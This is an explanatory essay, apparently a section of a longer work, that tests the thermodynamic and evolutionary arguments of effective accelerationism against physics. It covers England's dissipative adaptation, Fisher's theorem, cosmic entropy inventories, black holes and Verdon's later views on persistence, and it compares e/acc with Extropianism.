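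A defender could reply that the claim is about the long run. People now use about 30 times as much energy as they did in 1800, but historians can explain this by coal, steam engines, oil and a growing population, without England's formula. Those two centuries were also unusual, because energy use grew very slowly for most of human existence.

### Two theorems with similar names

The *Notes* derive dissipative adaptation from "the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". This runs together two different results.

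A fluctuation-dissipation theorem links the way a system jiggles when left alone to the way it resists a gentle push. Albert Einstein found an early example in 1905:

D = μkT

D measures how fast a small particle wanders in a fluid, and μ is the speed it reaches per unit of applied force. The same collisions with molecules cause both the wandering and the drag. A plastic bead a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at room temperature, wanders about its own width in a second. Anyone who measures this wandering can calculate the drag on the bead without having to pull it through the water. But the theorem holds only close to equilibrium, for small pushes.

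A fluctuation theorem also holds for violent pushes. Crooks's relation between a process and its reverse is one. Christopher Jarzynski had published a closely related result in 1997:

⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ = e^(−ΔF/kT)

W is the work done in one run of an experiment, such as pulling a folded strand of RNA straight, and ΔF is the difference in free energy between the folded and straight states at equilibrium. The work varies from run to run because molecules jostle the strand. Jarzynski's equality lets an experimenter recover ΔF from many runs, even if each run was too fast for the strand to stay near equilibrium.

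The two kinds of theorem meet when the pulling is slow. The values of W then follow a bell curve, and Jarzynski's equality becomes

⟨W⟩ − ΔF = σ²/2kT

where σ is the standard deviation of the work. The left side is the average work wasted as heat, so this is a fluctuation-dissipation relation. If the work varies with a standard deviation of 2 kT, the average waste is also 2 kT.

The founders' slip is fairly small, since England did start from Crooks's relation. It matters because living things and economies are far from equilibrium, where a fluctuation-dissipation theorem does not apply, so it could not support the founders' argument. Fluctuation theorems do apply there, but they do not favour growth over decay, since a tree obeys Crooks's relation both while it grows and while it rots.

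### Fisher's theorem and free markets

The founders argue that variety is valuable by citing the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fitness here is the number of surviving offspring, and variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

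Suppose half the bacteria in a dish leave two offspring each and the other half leave four. The mean number of offspring is three and the variance is one. In the next generation the faster strain makes up two thirds of the population, so the mean rises to 3⅓. The increase of a third equals the variance divided by the original mean.

This simple rule works for bacteria that copy themselves exactly. Fisher was writing about organisms with parents who mix their genes, and his theorem, in its modern form for separate generations, is

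change in mean fitness due to natural selection = V_A / w̄

Here w̄ is the mean fitness and V_A is the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part of the variance that comes from adding up the average effects of single genes. It excludes differences caused by luck, the environment and particular combinations of genes, because a parent passes on genes and not the combinations.

Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene tend to survive better than both people with none, who are more likely to die of malaria, and people with two, who have sickle-cell disease. Once the gene reaches a stable frequency, fitness still varies a great deal from person to person, but the additive variance is zero and selection no longer changes average fitness. Under the founders' version of the theorem, average fitness should instead keep rising.

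The theorem also covers only part of the change in mean fitness. When the dish fills up, both strains of bacteria leave fewer offspring, so mean fitness falls even as the faster strain spreads. Fisher counted such crowding as a change in the environment and left it out. His wording confused biologists for four decades, until George Price explained in 1972 that the theorem described a partial change.

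Similar arithmetic works for companies. In the 1990s the economist Stan Metcalfe studied models in which firms with lower costs gain customers in proportion to their advantage. The average cost in the industry then falls at a rate proportional to the variance in costs. This is a good reason to let firms try different methods, but it does not show that unregulated markets are best. A firm's fitness is whatever makes it grow, which includes better products but may also include lobbying and pouring waste into a river.

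More variance can also make things worse. Suppose every bacterium leaves three offspring, and a mutation then cuts half of them to one. The variance rises from zero to one, and the mean drops from three to two. Selection will then raise the mean back to three, but no higher. Variety is useful when some variants improve on what was there before, and the theorem does not guarantee that any will.

Selection also reduces variety. A firm that wins its whole market leaves customers with no alternatives, so a government that wants variety may need to break up monopolies. Verdon also worries about monopoly in AI. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he wants open-source systems, which anyone can use and modify, to stay close behind those of the leading companies.

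### Chaos and central control

The founders' other argument against central control is that society is chaotic, in the mathematical sense that small differences grow exponentially:

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

The constant λ is called the Lyapunov exponent. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, an error of a hundredth of a degree today grows to more than a degree in two weeks. According to the *Notes*, such error growth makes accurate control of a society "practically impossible", especially because officials lack information and use models simple enough for people to understand.

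This is a good argument against detailed long-range plans. It is weaker against control in general, because a controller can watch what happens and correct it. Wiener's thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can hold some chaotic systems in a regular cycle. The sensitivity that makes forecasts of such systems unreliable also lets small corrections have large effects. Central banks use feedback in a somewhat similar way, adjusting interest rates every few weeks as new figures come in, with mixed success.

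Verdon has a better point about what happens when the people in charge fail. Quantum computers store information in fragile units that stray noise can flip, so engineers spread each piece of information over many units to limit the damage from any one fault. Verdon compared this with OpenAI, where a few board members had almost brought down the company the month before the interview. He said the best error-correction schemes have several levels, each dealing with nearby faults, and well-run companies have a similar structure. Fridman replied that speeding AI up could concentrate power just as slowing it down could. The comparison with quantum computers supports spreading power out, but whether faster or slower development would do that depends on companies and governments.

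Verdon's appeal to chaos also creates a problem for his own forecasts. Asked for the probability that AI will kill most people, he said that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate it. Yet he also said that the laws of physics make the future "better and grander statistically". Some statistical forecasts are possible despite chaos. Nobody can predict the temperature in Montreal on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. If Verdon can forecast growth in this way, however, it may also be possible to estimate the risk of disaster.

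### Fire, rocks and gravity

Verdon told Fridman that life is a kind of fire that seeks out free energy and tries to grow. He said that the universe "wants to produce more entropy" and that living things help because they produce far more heat than a rock of similar mass.

A rock produces more entropy than he suggests. Under a clear midday sun, a dark 70-kilogram boulder about 37 centimetres across absorbs nearly 100 watts and turns it all into heat, so it produces about as much entropy per second as a resting adult. People produce more than the boulder once you count their machines, because the world uses about 2,300 watts of fuel and electricity per person. Dissipation on that scale does depend on intelligence, but it also depends on what people choose to do with their intelligence. A person who lives quietly in a small house uses less energy but is just as alive.

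Fridman asked whether people should be wary of reducing civilization to an equation. Verdon answered that thermodynamics is like gravity, which people cannot choose to disobey, though he described growth as a statistical tendency rather than a certainty. People don't need a movement to promote gravity, but Verdon thinks e/acc is necessary because of what he calls hyperstition, the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely. If beliefs can decide between growth and decline, the second law permits both, and people need some other reason to choose growth.

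The most direct of several such reasons in the interview is Verdon's statement of the movement's core thesis, that adaptation driven by thermodynamics produced us and "that process is good and we should keep it going". This is a more candid bridge premise than the will of the universe. It might appeal to anyone who is glad to exist, though people can be grateful for a process without wanting more of it. Natural selection, for example, produced us largely through starvation and disease, which hardly anyone wants to continue.

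Verdon also said that people have a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilization could support. Georgescu-Roegen had also appealed to the claims of future people, but he concluded that the economy should shrink to leave them enough coal and ore. Verdon concluded that it should grow so that more of them can exist. They disagree about how many resources there are and whether we owe anything to people who will exist only if we make room for them. Verdon also argued that people cooperate more when an economy is growing than when they have to divide a shrinking one, which is a plausible political claim that does not depend on physics.

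Verdon measures progress by energy rather than happiness, which he associates with effective altruism, because he thinks energy is objective and hard to fake. He wants civilization to climb the Kardashev scale, and defines Type I as using as much power as the Earth receives in sunlight. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, 17 times Sagan's figure for Type I. Reaching it would take about 540 years at the 2025 growth rate.

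Nobody could live comfortably on a planet that reached this target. To reach it with sunlight alone, people would have to capture all the light that clouds, ice and sand now reflect, as well as the light that plants need. This would raise the Earth's radiating temperature from 255 K to about 279 K, and using fusion or fission instead would raise it further. The founders have a consistent answer, because they want to expand into space, where they expect to find most of the free energy.

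### Two kinds of entropy

Later in the interview Verdon said that e/acc is "pushing for entropy, novelty, disruption, malleability, speed". By "entropy" he now meant variety in ideas and ways of living, whereas earlier he had meant heat from used-up free energy. A society can have one without the other. A monastery of original thinkers has variety but uses little energy, while an empire in which everyone drives the same car uses a lot of energy with little variety.

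He also said that the best systems balance order against chaos, and that e/acc only seems extreme because the balance had shifted toward constraint. The formula for free energy, F = U − TS, describes such a balance. At low temperatures, matter reaches its lowest free energy mainly by lowering U, and water freezes into orderly ice. At high temperatures, TS counts for more and the ice melts. Society has no temperature in this sense to set the balance, so someone who thinks it has too many rules must point to particular rules that do harm.

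### Against entropy and for entropy production

Extropians called for a fight against entropy, while the founders of e/acc want to produce more of it. The same process can do both, because lowering the entropy of one thing usually raises total entropy.

Suppose a plant turns seawater into fresh water. Making a cubic metre takes at least about 1 kilowatt-hour of work if half the seawater becomes fresh. A good modern plant uses about 3. At 300 K, the entropy changes come to roughly:

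- the fresh water and leftover brine, compared with the seawater: −12,000 J/K
- the surroundings, which receive 3 kilowatt-hours of heat: +36,000 J/K
- total: +24,000 J/K

The plant reduces the entropy of the water but increases total entropy. An Extropian can emphasize the first effect and a follower of e/acc the second, though they agree on every number and both value the water.

A new plant that used only 2 kilowatt-hours to make the same amount of water would raise total entropy by only 12,000 J/K. Anyone who wants order or water should prefer the new plant, but someone who literally wants to maximize entropy production should prefer the old one, or should want people to use the saved electricity for something else.

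Verdon seems to prefer the more efficient machine. He founded Extropic, which aims to make computer chips that use the random motion of electrons instead of suppressing it. The Atlas Society's *Gill Verdon* describes these chips as far more energy-efficient. That efficiency is compatible with e/acc if cheaper computing leads people to compute so much more that total energy use rises, as has often happened with cheaper lighting. But in that case he values the computing, and the extra entropy is a side effect.

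### How e/acc differs from extropy

| | Extropy | e/acc |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to entropy | Resist it, in the everyday sense of decay | Produce more of it by capturing more free energy |
| Role of physics | A metaphor | A literal premise |
| Source of value | Human flourishing | The growth of civilization and intelligence, which physics is supposed to favour |
| Markets | Central in the early principles, one means among others by 1998 | A form of intelligence that should guide new technology |
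| Human form | People may redesign their bodies or leave them behind | No special loyalty to biology |
| Death | A problem to solve | Necessary for renewal, though people should live longer |

Disproving England's theory would remove the first premise of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* but would not affect More's values. However, e/acc's founders have made a claim definite enough to be wrong, something Burkhead could not get from More in 1996.

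Extropianism and e/acc began with similar views on markets. More's early principles praised spontaneous order much as the founders of e/acc praise competition, and both distrusted central planners. *On Max More's Extropianism* describes his movement's later shift from libertarianism towards liberalism. Verdon's position is also less absolute than e/acc's slogans suggest. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, and he expected customers to favour reliable products. Such liability requires courts and laws that define harm.

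The founders of e/acc were mostly wrong to contrast themselves with transhumanists over the human form. They wrote that they had no particular allegiance to biology, "in contrast to transhumanism", and compared loyalty to the human form with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But Extropians had discussed uploading minds into computers since the early 1990s. The two groups do differ in emphasis, since Extropians mostly wanted to survive the change themselves, whereas the founders of e/acc care about intelligence spreading, whoever or whatever has it.

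The two movements disagree more sharply about death. Verdon said, "I am for death", and linked this to the word "dissipation" in dissipative adaptation. That link is only a play on words, because a living body constantly dissipates free energy and stops soon after it dies. He gave a better reason when he asked people to imagine a king who never died. Rulers and companies that last for ever can block newer and better ones. An Extropian could answer that elections and bankruptcy deal with this problem without requiring everyone to die.

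### Influence and resemblance

The founders' *Notes* credit England with the physics, Fisher with the theorem about variance and the British philosopher Nick Land with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They do not mention extropy. Some of the movement's vocabulary, including "hyperstition" and "technocapital singularity", also comes from Land and his circle at the University of Warwick in the 1990s.

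Land's accelerationism was much bleaker than anything in the Principles of Extropy. Ecstatic Integration, which contrasts it with Californian transhumanism, quotes him as having no interest in liberating the human species, only "the means of production". The founders of e/acc adopted his view of capitalism as a machine with its own direction and added a cheerfulness that looks Californian. It is harder to establish whether they got that from Extropians.

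In November 2024, Max More announced an essay on effective accelerationism (e/acc) in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. In his summary, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, More traces e/acc to "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and to several writers on the singularity. He says that e/acc's founders misdescribed transhumanism, and he criticizes their instruction to follow the will of the universe, but he concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong". He also outlines his own version, which puts longer lives first.

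More knows the earlier movement as well as anyone, though he also has an interest in being seen as a forerunner of the later one. Both movements do celebrate growth, trust markets and look forward to expansion into space. But by 2022 people in the technology industry had absorbed such ideas from science fiction, from one another and from many former Extropians, so the founders of effective accelerationism could have arrived at them without reading the Principles.

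The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, which he founded in 2022, the same year as e/acc, is the most suggestive clue to a link to the Extropians. "Extropic" was their own adjective, which More defined in 2003 as describing whatever embodies or furthers extropy. Verdon told Fridman that the company grew out of frustration with quantum computers, which need constant protection from noise, but he did not explain the name. It may be a tribute. It would also be a natural choice for a physicist who wanted a word that sounded like the opposite of "entropic". J. Neil Schulman had already chosen it for that reason in his 1983 novel *The Rainbow Cadenza*, where it describes a kind of scale in visual music.

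At least one Extropian welcomed e/acc without claiming that it descended from extropy. Giulio Prisco, who joined the Extropian movement in the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to extropy. Although e/acc was mostly about AI at the time, he thought it was really about everything the Extropians used to discuss, from biotechnology and uploading to space travel. He thought both movements shared a spirit with the Italian futurists, who admired fast trains, and with cosmism, which looks forward to humanity's expansion through the universe. He was looking for reasons not to call himself an e/acc and had found none.

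Prisco also agreed that people should align with the will of the universe. He did not dispute the founders' account of how life began, but he expected that explaining life and consciousness would require new physics, perhaps very different from today's. For him, at least, the wish to expand into space came first and did not depend on what the new physics turned out to be.

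## Whether entropy production favours life and intelligence on cosmic scales

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) ask people to follow the will of the universe, which is a moral demand. They also predict that matter will tend to form arrangements that capture and dissipate more free energy, and that these arrangements will be living and intelligent. This prediction could be true even if nobody had any reason to help bring it about.

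In December 2023 the user dr_s examined England's theory of dissipative adaptation in *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, a rationality and AI forum. dr_s found no mistake in England's derivation but asked what it could be used to predict. The best results in thermodynamics need very little detail about the system. If you draw a boundary around a human body, the energy and matter that go in must eventually come out, whatever the organs do in between. A comparably powerful theory of adaptation would let someone draw a boundary around a planet, make a few measurements and say whether life was likely to develop inside.

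England's theory applies to a system with movable parts and measurable properties, such as the number of bacteria in a dish. The system must also exchange heat with surroundings at a steady temperature, and something outside must do work on it. Almost anything has parts and measurable properties, so in practice whether the theory applies depends on the surroundings and the outside work.

### A tree and bare soil

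Suppose an invisible wall surrounds a tree and the dark soil it grows in, and only radiation can cross. Around midday, about 1,000 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre. The leaves turn most of this into heat immediately and store a little as sugar, which the tree burns later. Without the tree, the soil absorbs the light and warms up. Either way, nearly all the energy ends up as heat at about 300 K, and each square metre produces roughly 3 J/K of entropy per second. The tree uses some of the light first, but the dissipated work in England's formula is about the same in both cases, so the other terms must determine the outcome.

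dr_s tries to guess those terms. Bare soil is closer to thermal equilibrium, which counts in its favour. The formula also favours changes that are easier to reverse, and dr_s thinks that a rotten seed could turn back into a sound one more easily than a full-grown tree could. By this reasoning the soil should win. But a healthy seed in good soil usually grows, so at least one of the guesses must be badly wrong. This mistake actually helps dr_s's main argument. Anyone who wants to use the formula to predict that a tree will grow has to estimate the same terms, and has no better way to do it.

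### The Earth and Mercury

dr_s then moves the boundary out to enclose the whole Earth, and compares it with Mercury. Mercury receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, depending on where it is in its orbit, but its radius is only 0.38 of the Earth's. Over a full orbit the two differences almost exactly cancel, and about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts fall on each planet. Mercury's dark rock absorbs about nine tenths of this, or 1.6 × 10¹⁷ watts, whereas the Earth, with its clouds and ice, absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷. The lifeless planet therefore turns more sunlight into heat.

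The Earth ranks above Mercury if one counts entropy instead of energy. Mercury radiates its heat mostly from sunlit rock, at an average of about 550 K, so it produces about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ J/K of entropy per second, a little over half the Earth's 4.5 × 10¹⁴. But this is because the Earth is farther from the Sun and therefore cooler. A lifeless Earth that reflected the same share of sunlight would radiate at the same 255 K and produce just as much entropy. Life can change the total slightly by making the surface darker or lighter.

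People have hardly changed it either. Burning coal releases energy from sunlight that plants stored long ago. Nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise stay in the uranium for far longer, but they produce roughly 10¹² watts of heat, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

Mercury is a counterexample to the popular idea that more dissipation makes life more likely, but not to England's formula, which compares two possible outcomes for the same system under the same drive. Applying the formula to the Earth would mean comparing a living Earth with a dead one, starting from the same young planet. The work term would be nearly equal for both, as with the tree, and the answer would depend on chemistry. dr_s imagines a planet at 200 °C and asks whether silicon-based life could arise there. Filling in the formula's terms would require studying how silicon compounds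 behave at that temperature, which a biologist without the formula would do anyway.

### A universe with no drive

The founders of e/acc write about the universe as a whole, where England's assumptions don't hold. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it. The closest thing it has to surroundings is the cosmic event horizon, a boundary about 16 billion light years away. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves a galaxy beyond this boundary today will never reach us. In theory, the horizon radiates at around 10⁻³⁰ K, so it can act as a very cold heat bath. But a heat bath alone supplies no work, and a system with a bath but no drive moves towards equilibrium, which for the universe is heat death.

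The founders could restrict their claim to the parts of the universe that do have a drive, such as planets that orbit stars. These are at least the right kind of system, though far more complicated than the hopping particle for which Perunov and colleagues worked out their mechanism. The claim would then be that life may have an advantage wherever there is starlight, for as long as the stars last, and it would not cover where the universe as a whole is heading.

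dr_s also doubts that there is enough time. Dividing produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ k of entropy in an E. coli bacterium and its surroundings, so the exact reverse should happen about once in 10^(1.4 × 10¹¹) seconds. If a living world can die in some equally irreversible way, it will never come back by the same path. That is correct, but it might come back by another one. Life could begin again from simple chemicals, as it presumably did the first time, and nobody knows how long that usually takes.

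### What has produced the entropy so far

If living things were the universe's main way of producing entropy, as Verdon's remarks to Fridman suggest, they should account for a noticeable share of existing entropy, or at least be on course to. *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe* (Egan and Lineweaver, 2009) inventoried the entropy of the observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues, 2024) repeated the inventory with newer data. The figures below are in units of k.

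| Component | Egan and Lineweaver | Profumo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 5.9 × 10⁹⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁹⁶ |
| Cosmic microwave background | 5.4 × 10⁸⁹ | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Neutrinos from the early universe | 5.2 × 10⁸⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Starlight, including what dust has re-emitted | about 10⁸⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁸⁷ |
| Gas between stars and galaxies | 7.1 × 10⁸¹ | at most 10⁸³ |
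| Stars | 9.5 × 10⁷⁹ | about 2–6 × 10⁸¹ |

(Egan and Lineweaver's own table has 9.5 × 10⁸⁰ for the stars, but the density and volume they give multiply to a tenth of that.)

Supermassive black holes sit at the centres of galaxies and weigh from millions to billions of Suns. The microwave background is light left over from the hot early universe, long before there were planets. The event horizon may also have an entropy, which would be far larger than everything in the table. Egan and Lineweaver put it at 2.6 × 10¹²² k and Profumo and colleagues at 3.0 × 10¹²² k. Egan and Lineweaver caution that this may be only an upper limit on the entropy of the contents, and so a large overestimate of the actual amount.

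Planets and organisms contribute too little entropy to have a row in the table. In 4.5 billion years the Earth has produced about 5 × 10⁵⁴ k of entropy, almost all of which it would have produced without life. If each of the roughly 10²³ stars in the observable universe had an Earth of the same age, together these planets would have produced about half the entropy of one black hole of three solar masses.

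### How much entropy a black hole has

Black holes dominate the inventory because of a formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking worked out in the 1970s. For a black hole that does not spin, it is

S = 4πkGM² / ħc

M is the mass of the black hole, G is Newton's gravitational constant, c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k. The entropy grows with the square of the mass, so doubling the mass quadruples the entropy. This is why a few very heavy black holes have more entropy than all the others. According to *Entropy of the Universe and Hierarchical Dark Matter* (2022), if everything except the supermassive black holes vanished, the total entropy would hardly change.

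The two inventories' figures for these black holes differ by a factor of about 360. *Biocosmology* (2022), a paper on the place of life in cosmology, uses the older and larger figure. The smaller one seems hard to reconcile with what astronomers see nearby. The black hole in the galaxy M87 has a mass of 6 × 10⁹ Suns, so by the formula its entropy is about 4 × 10⁹⁶ k. The newer total allows only about 230,000 black holes like it, or one in every cube of space 1.2 billion light years across. But M87 is about 54 million light years away, and astronomers have found several black holes at least as heavy within 350 million light years. The older total is therefore probably more accurate. With either total, these black holes have at least ten thousand times as much entropy as everything else in the table combined.

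Nobody has measured a black hole's entropy directly, and *On the nature of cosmological time* (2015) leaves black holes out of its inventory. It suggests that one might reject the formula for their entropy, or hold that entropy behind a horizon does not affect the budget outside. Without black holes, the microwave background dominates the entropy budget, which is no more favourable to life.

Excluding horizons, dust is the largest source of entropy to have appeared since the early universe. Grains absorb starlight and re-emit it as a larger number of weaker, infrared photons. Raphael Bousso and his collaborators, whose result Profumo and colleagues confirm, used this to argue for a real connection between entropy and life. Observers need free energy, so Bousso's group treated the entropy that matter produces as a rough guide to how many observers a universe would contain. With this assumption,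 they reproduced the observed strength of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. This is some evidence that entropy production and observers occur in the same kind of universe, because both need galaxies, stars and heavy elements, though the dust would produce just as much entropy without observers.

### Bacteria against black holes

A defender of e/acc could answer that life has only just started and grows exponentially, but exponential growth would soon run out of material. dr_s calculates that a colony of E. coli would need 223 doublings, or about three days, to match the entropy of all the stars within the event horizon. The colony would then weigh around 10⁵² kilograms, more than all the ordinary matter in that region.

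A kilogram of material can also produce far more entropy by falling into a black hole than by becoming bacteria. Growing a kilogram of E. coli produces about 3 × 10²⁶ k, while dropping a kilogram of anything into a black hole of ten solar masses adds about 10⁴⁸ k. Any black hole heavier than about six million tonnes, roughly the mass of the Great Pyramid of Giza, would gain more entropy from the kilogram than the bacteria produce by growing.

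A civilization can do much more than bacteria can, so dr_s also considered one that uses all the starlight of a galaxy. It discovers that two black holes of three solar masses each are going to merge near an inhabited system, and it pushes one of them aside. By the formula, the merger would have changed the entropy as follows:

- before: 2 × 3² × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k = 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k
- after: 6² × 1.05 × 10⁷⁷ k = 3.8 × 10⁷⁸ k
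- gain: 1.9 × 10⁷⁸ k, or 2.6 × 10⁵⁵ J/K

This assumes the merged black hole has the full six solar masses and no spin. In reality, about 5 per cent of the mass would escape as gravitational waves, and the black hole would spin, which lowers its entropy for a given mass. These corrections reduce the gain to about 1.5 × 10⁵⁵ J/K.

A galaxy like ours gives out roughly 10³⁷ watts of starlight. If the civilization released all of it as waste heat at 2.7 K, the temperature of the microwave background, it would produce 3.7 × 10³⁶ J/K of entropy every second, or 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ J/K a year. It would need about 130 billion years, nearly ten times the present age of the universe, to make up for preventing one merger. This estimate is generous, because releasing heat at that temperature would require a radiator of unlimited size. At 300 K, the civilization would need about 14 trillion years.

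dr_s's own answer, given to a reader below the post, was over 3 trillion years. It assumes a civilization with about a twelfth of the entropy output used here. The post's author also gave the gain from the merger as 3 × 10⁵⁴ J/K, a tenth of what the uncorrected formula yields. With that gain the answer should have been about 300 billion years, so the stated answer fits the formula better than the stated gain does. The conclusion is the same for any of these figures. Black holes merge without help, and gravitational-wave detectors have recorded a couple of hundred mergers, mostly between heavier black holes than these.

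This arithmetic disproves the claim that the universe produces its entropy mainly through life. It is less relevant to England's theory, which is about the work a drive does on matter, because the growth of a black hole is not an example of such work.

### Smaller boundaries

Perhaps the principle works only for smaller systems. As a black hole, the Earth would have an entropy of about 10⁶⁶ k, which would take almost 10²¹ years to produce at the Earth's present rate. The Earth has not become a black hole because something would first have to squeeze it into a ball less than two centimetres across, and the strength of rock prevents gravity from doing that. dr_s accepts that, given such barriers, life might maximize entropy production on the surface of a planet.

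In some places a living structure would clearly increase entropy production. Sunlight passes almost unchanged through a box of air 100 metres above the ground, so anything in the box that absorbed the light would greatly increase dissipation there. Similarly, the Sun's planets intercept only about four billionths of its light, and much of the rest will travel through space for billions of years without hitting anything. A civilization that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors and released the heat at 300 K would produce nearly three billion times as much entropy as the Earth does now. A tree on dark soil would not increase dissipation nearly as much, because the soil would have absorbed the light anyway.

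Such cases are the best physical support for e/acc, but they cannot establish a general tendency. The ground below the box of air absorbs the same light, so a slightly taller box, extended down to include the ground, would give the opposite result. Without a rule for choosing the boundary in advance, anyone can find one that makes life look favoured and another that does not. The extra dissipation also does not make solar collectors likely to appear, since that depends as well on how hard it is to get from a planet of microbes to solar collectors.

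A related proposal, the maximum entropy production principle, holds that systems out of equilibrium settle into the state that produces entropy fastest within their constraints. Lineweaver argues in *Cosmological and Biological Reproducibility* that the principle seems to apply only to structures that form reliably. If the history of the universe were rerun, stars and galaxies would form again, so the principle should cover them. Whether it covers life depends on how far evolution would repeat itself. Biologists disagree about that, and the Earth provides only one history to study.

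### Dark surfaces and useful energy

Some defenders say that a tree dissipates more than soil, which is sometimes true. Leaves absorb more light than pale sand, and evaporating water keeps them cool, so they give off heat at a lower temperature and that heat carries more entropy. But dark, wet soil can absorb more light than leaves do, and fresh asphalt reflects only about 5 per cent of sunlight, compared with 20 per cent or more for grass. If absorbing light is the test, a car park does better than a meadow. dr_s gives another non-living example, a very dark solar panel that powers an electric heater. Someone could reply that only living things build car parks and solar panels, but life existed for nearly four billion years before it built either.

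The founders' word "utility" suggests that they may instead care about capturing energy for use. This answers the objection about black holes, which do not put the energy that falls into them to use, and capturing free energy may be a reasonable measure of progress. dr_s is sympathetic to something similar, a "thermodynamic GDP" that would measure the number and complexity of the steps by which a system extracts useful work from a flow of energy, but does not expect it to follow simple rules.

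But someone who makes this reply can no longer rely on England's formula, in which work counts equally whether or not it is useful to anything. Natural selection does favour organisms that use captured energy to survive and reproduce, as Lotka argued a century ago. However, selection can begin only once something reproduces, and it often favours organisms that use less energy. Many parasites have lost organs their ancestors had, and cave fish have lost their eyes, which need energy and are useless in the dark.

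## Free-energy capture and persistence as measures of progress, 2025 to 2026

By 2025 Guillaume Verdon was defending a version of effective accelerationism in which persistence and growth matter more than producing entropy. He explained it in two long interviews. The first, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pushing compute to the limits of physics* (2025), was with Maxwell Ramstead, a colleague of the British neuroscientist Karl Friston. The physicist Steve Hsu conducted most of the second, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism* (July 2026).

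Verdon argues that any lifelike system must capture free energy to maintain itself and grow, so whatever lasts must be good at capturing it. He treats pleasure and pain as noisy, biased estimates of whether a creature will last. In his view, people who try to maximize pleasure are therefore pursuing the estimate rather than persistence itself, and they end up with slot machines and addictive videos. He thinks they should aim for persistence and measure progress by the free energy that civilization captures, which he equates with the Kardashev scale. He advises each person to follow the "Kardashev gradient" by choosing the available action that most helps civilization climb the scale.

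In 2022 the founders praised matter for turning free energy into entropy, which makes an explosion look like progress. Verdon has since addressed this problem. In *Pushing compute to the limits of physics* (2025), a speaker who is evidently Verdon (the machine-made transcript does not label speakers) said that blowing up the planet would burn a lot of free energy, but that over an infinite time horizon it is much better to conserve free energy and use it to secure more. In the 2026 interview he said that nuclear weapons are pure chaos, whereas intelligence creates order.

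On this view, entropy is a by-product of a growing civilization, and producing less of it for the same growth is better. Verdon can therefore prefer the desalination plant that uses 2 kilowatt-hours to the one that uses 3. This is close to Ostwald's rule against waste, with growth as the purpose.

### "Energy minus entropy"

Verdon told Hsu that free energy is "energy minus entropy". The formula is energy minus temperature times entropy (F = U − TS). Without the temperature, the subtraction makes no sense, because energy is measured in joules and entropy in joules per kelvin. Leaving it out is a natural slip in conversation, but the temperature greatly affects the result.

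Suppose a bath holds 150 litres of water at 315 K (42 °C) in a room at 300 K. Compared with the same water at room temperature, it has:

- extra energy: 9.4 million joules
- extra entropy: 31,000 joules per kelvin
- extra entropy times the room's temperature: 9.2 million joules
- free energy: 0.23 million joules

A full laptop battery holds only a fortieth as much energy as the bath but can do about as much work. Subtracting the entropy without multiplying it by the temperature would mean taking 31,000 from 9.4 million, which would wrongly suggest that nearly all the heat in the bath could do work.

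Verdon also told Hsu that the value of knowledge follows from this definition. Some physics supports this claim. In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard imagined a box containing a single molecule. Someone who knows which half the molecule is in can put a piston in the other half and let the molecule push it, which yields up to kT ln 2 of work, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K. One more bit of knowledge about the gas makes that much more work available.

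Szilard's formula applies to knowledge of where molecules are. An engineer who invents a better turbine learns nothing new about the molecules in the steam, and the steam's free energy is unchanged. Her invention is valuable because it lets people capture more of that energy. Nearly all the knowledge that a civilization needs is like hers, and the formula does not apply to it.

### What has to last, and for how long

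Some things need a constant supply of free energy to last. The convection cells in a pan of heated oil disappear soon after the heat goes off, and *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) describes such order as persisting only through continuous dissipation. Other things last without a supply of free energy because little disturbs them, such as zircon crystals from Western Australia that are up to 4.4 billion years old.

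Verdon makes his claim about lifelike systems, which excludes crystals. But even among animals, faster energy use does not mean a longer life. A shrew uses energy far faster per gram than a giant tortoise, yet the shrew lives for a year or two and the tortoise for more than a century. A star has limited fuel, so burning it faster shortens its life. A star ten times as heavy as the Sun has ten times as much fuel but shines several thousand times as brightly, so it lasts about 25 million years, compared with 10 billion for the Sun.

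Verdon also leaves unclear what is supposed to persist. He applies the word to people, genes, ideas, companies and civilizations, and the differences matter for his account of pain. People who are born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so pain does help a body to last. But natural selection shaped pleasure and pain according to how well they helped to copy genes, which can conflict with lasting. Pacific salmon, for example, die after they spawn. Verdon's own example is a painful break-up, which he explains as a lower chance of passing on your genes. But he wants people to maximize how long civilization holds together, which he calls its coherence time. A feeling that estimates your chance of passing on your genes, however noisily, need not also estimate civilization's coherence time.

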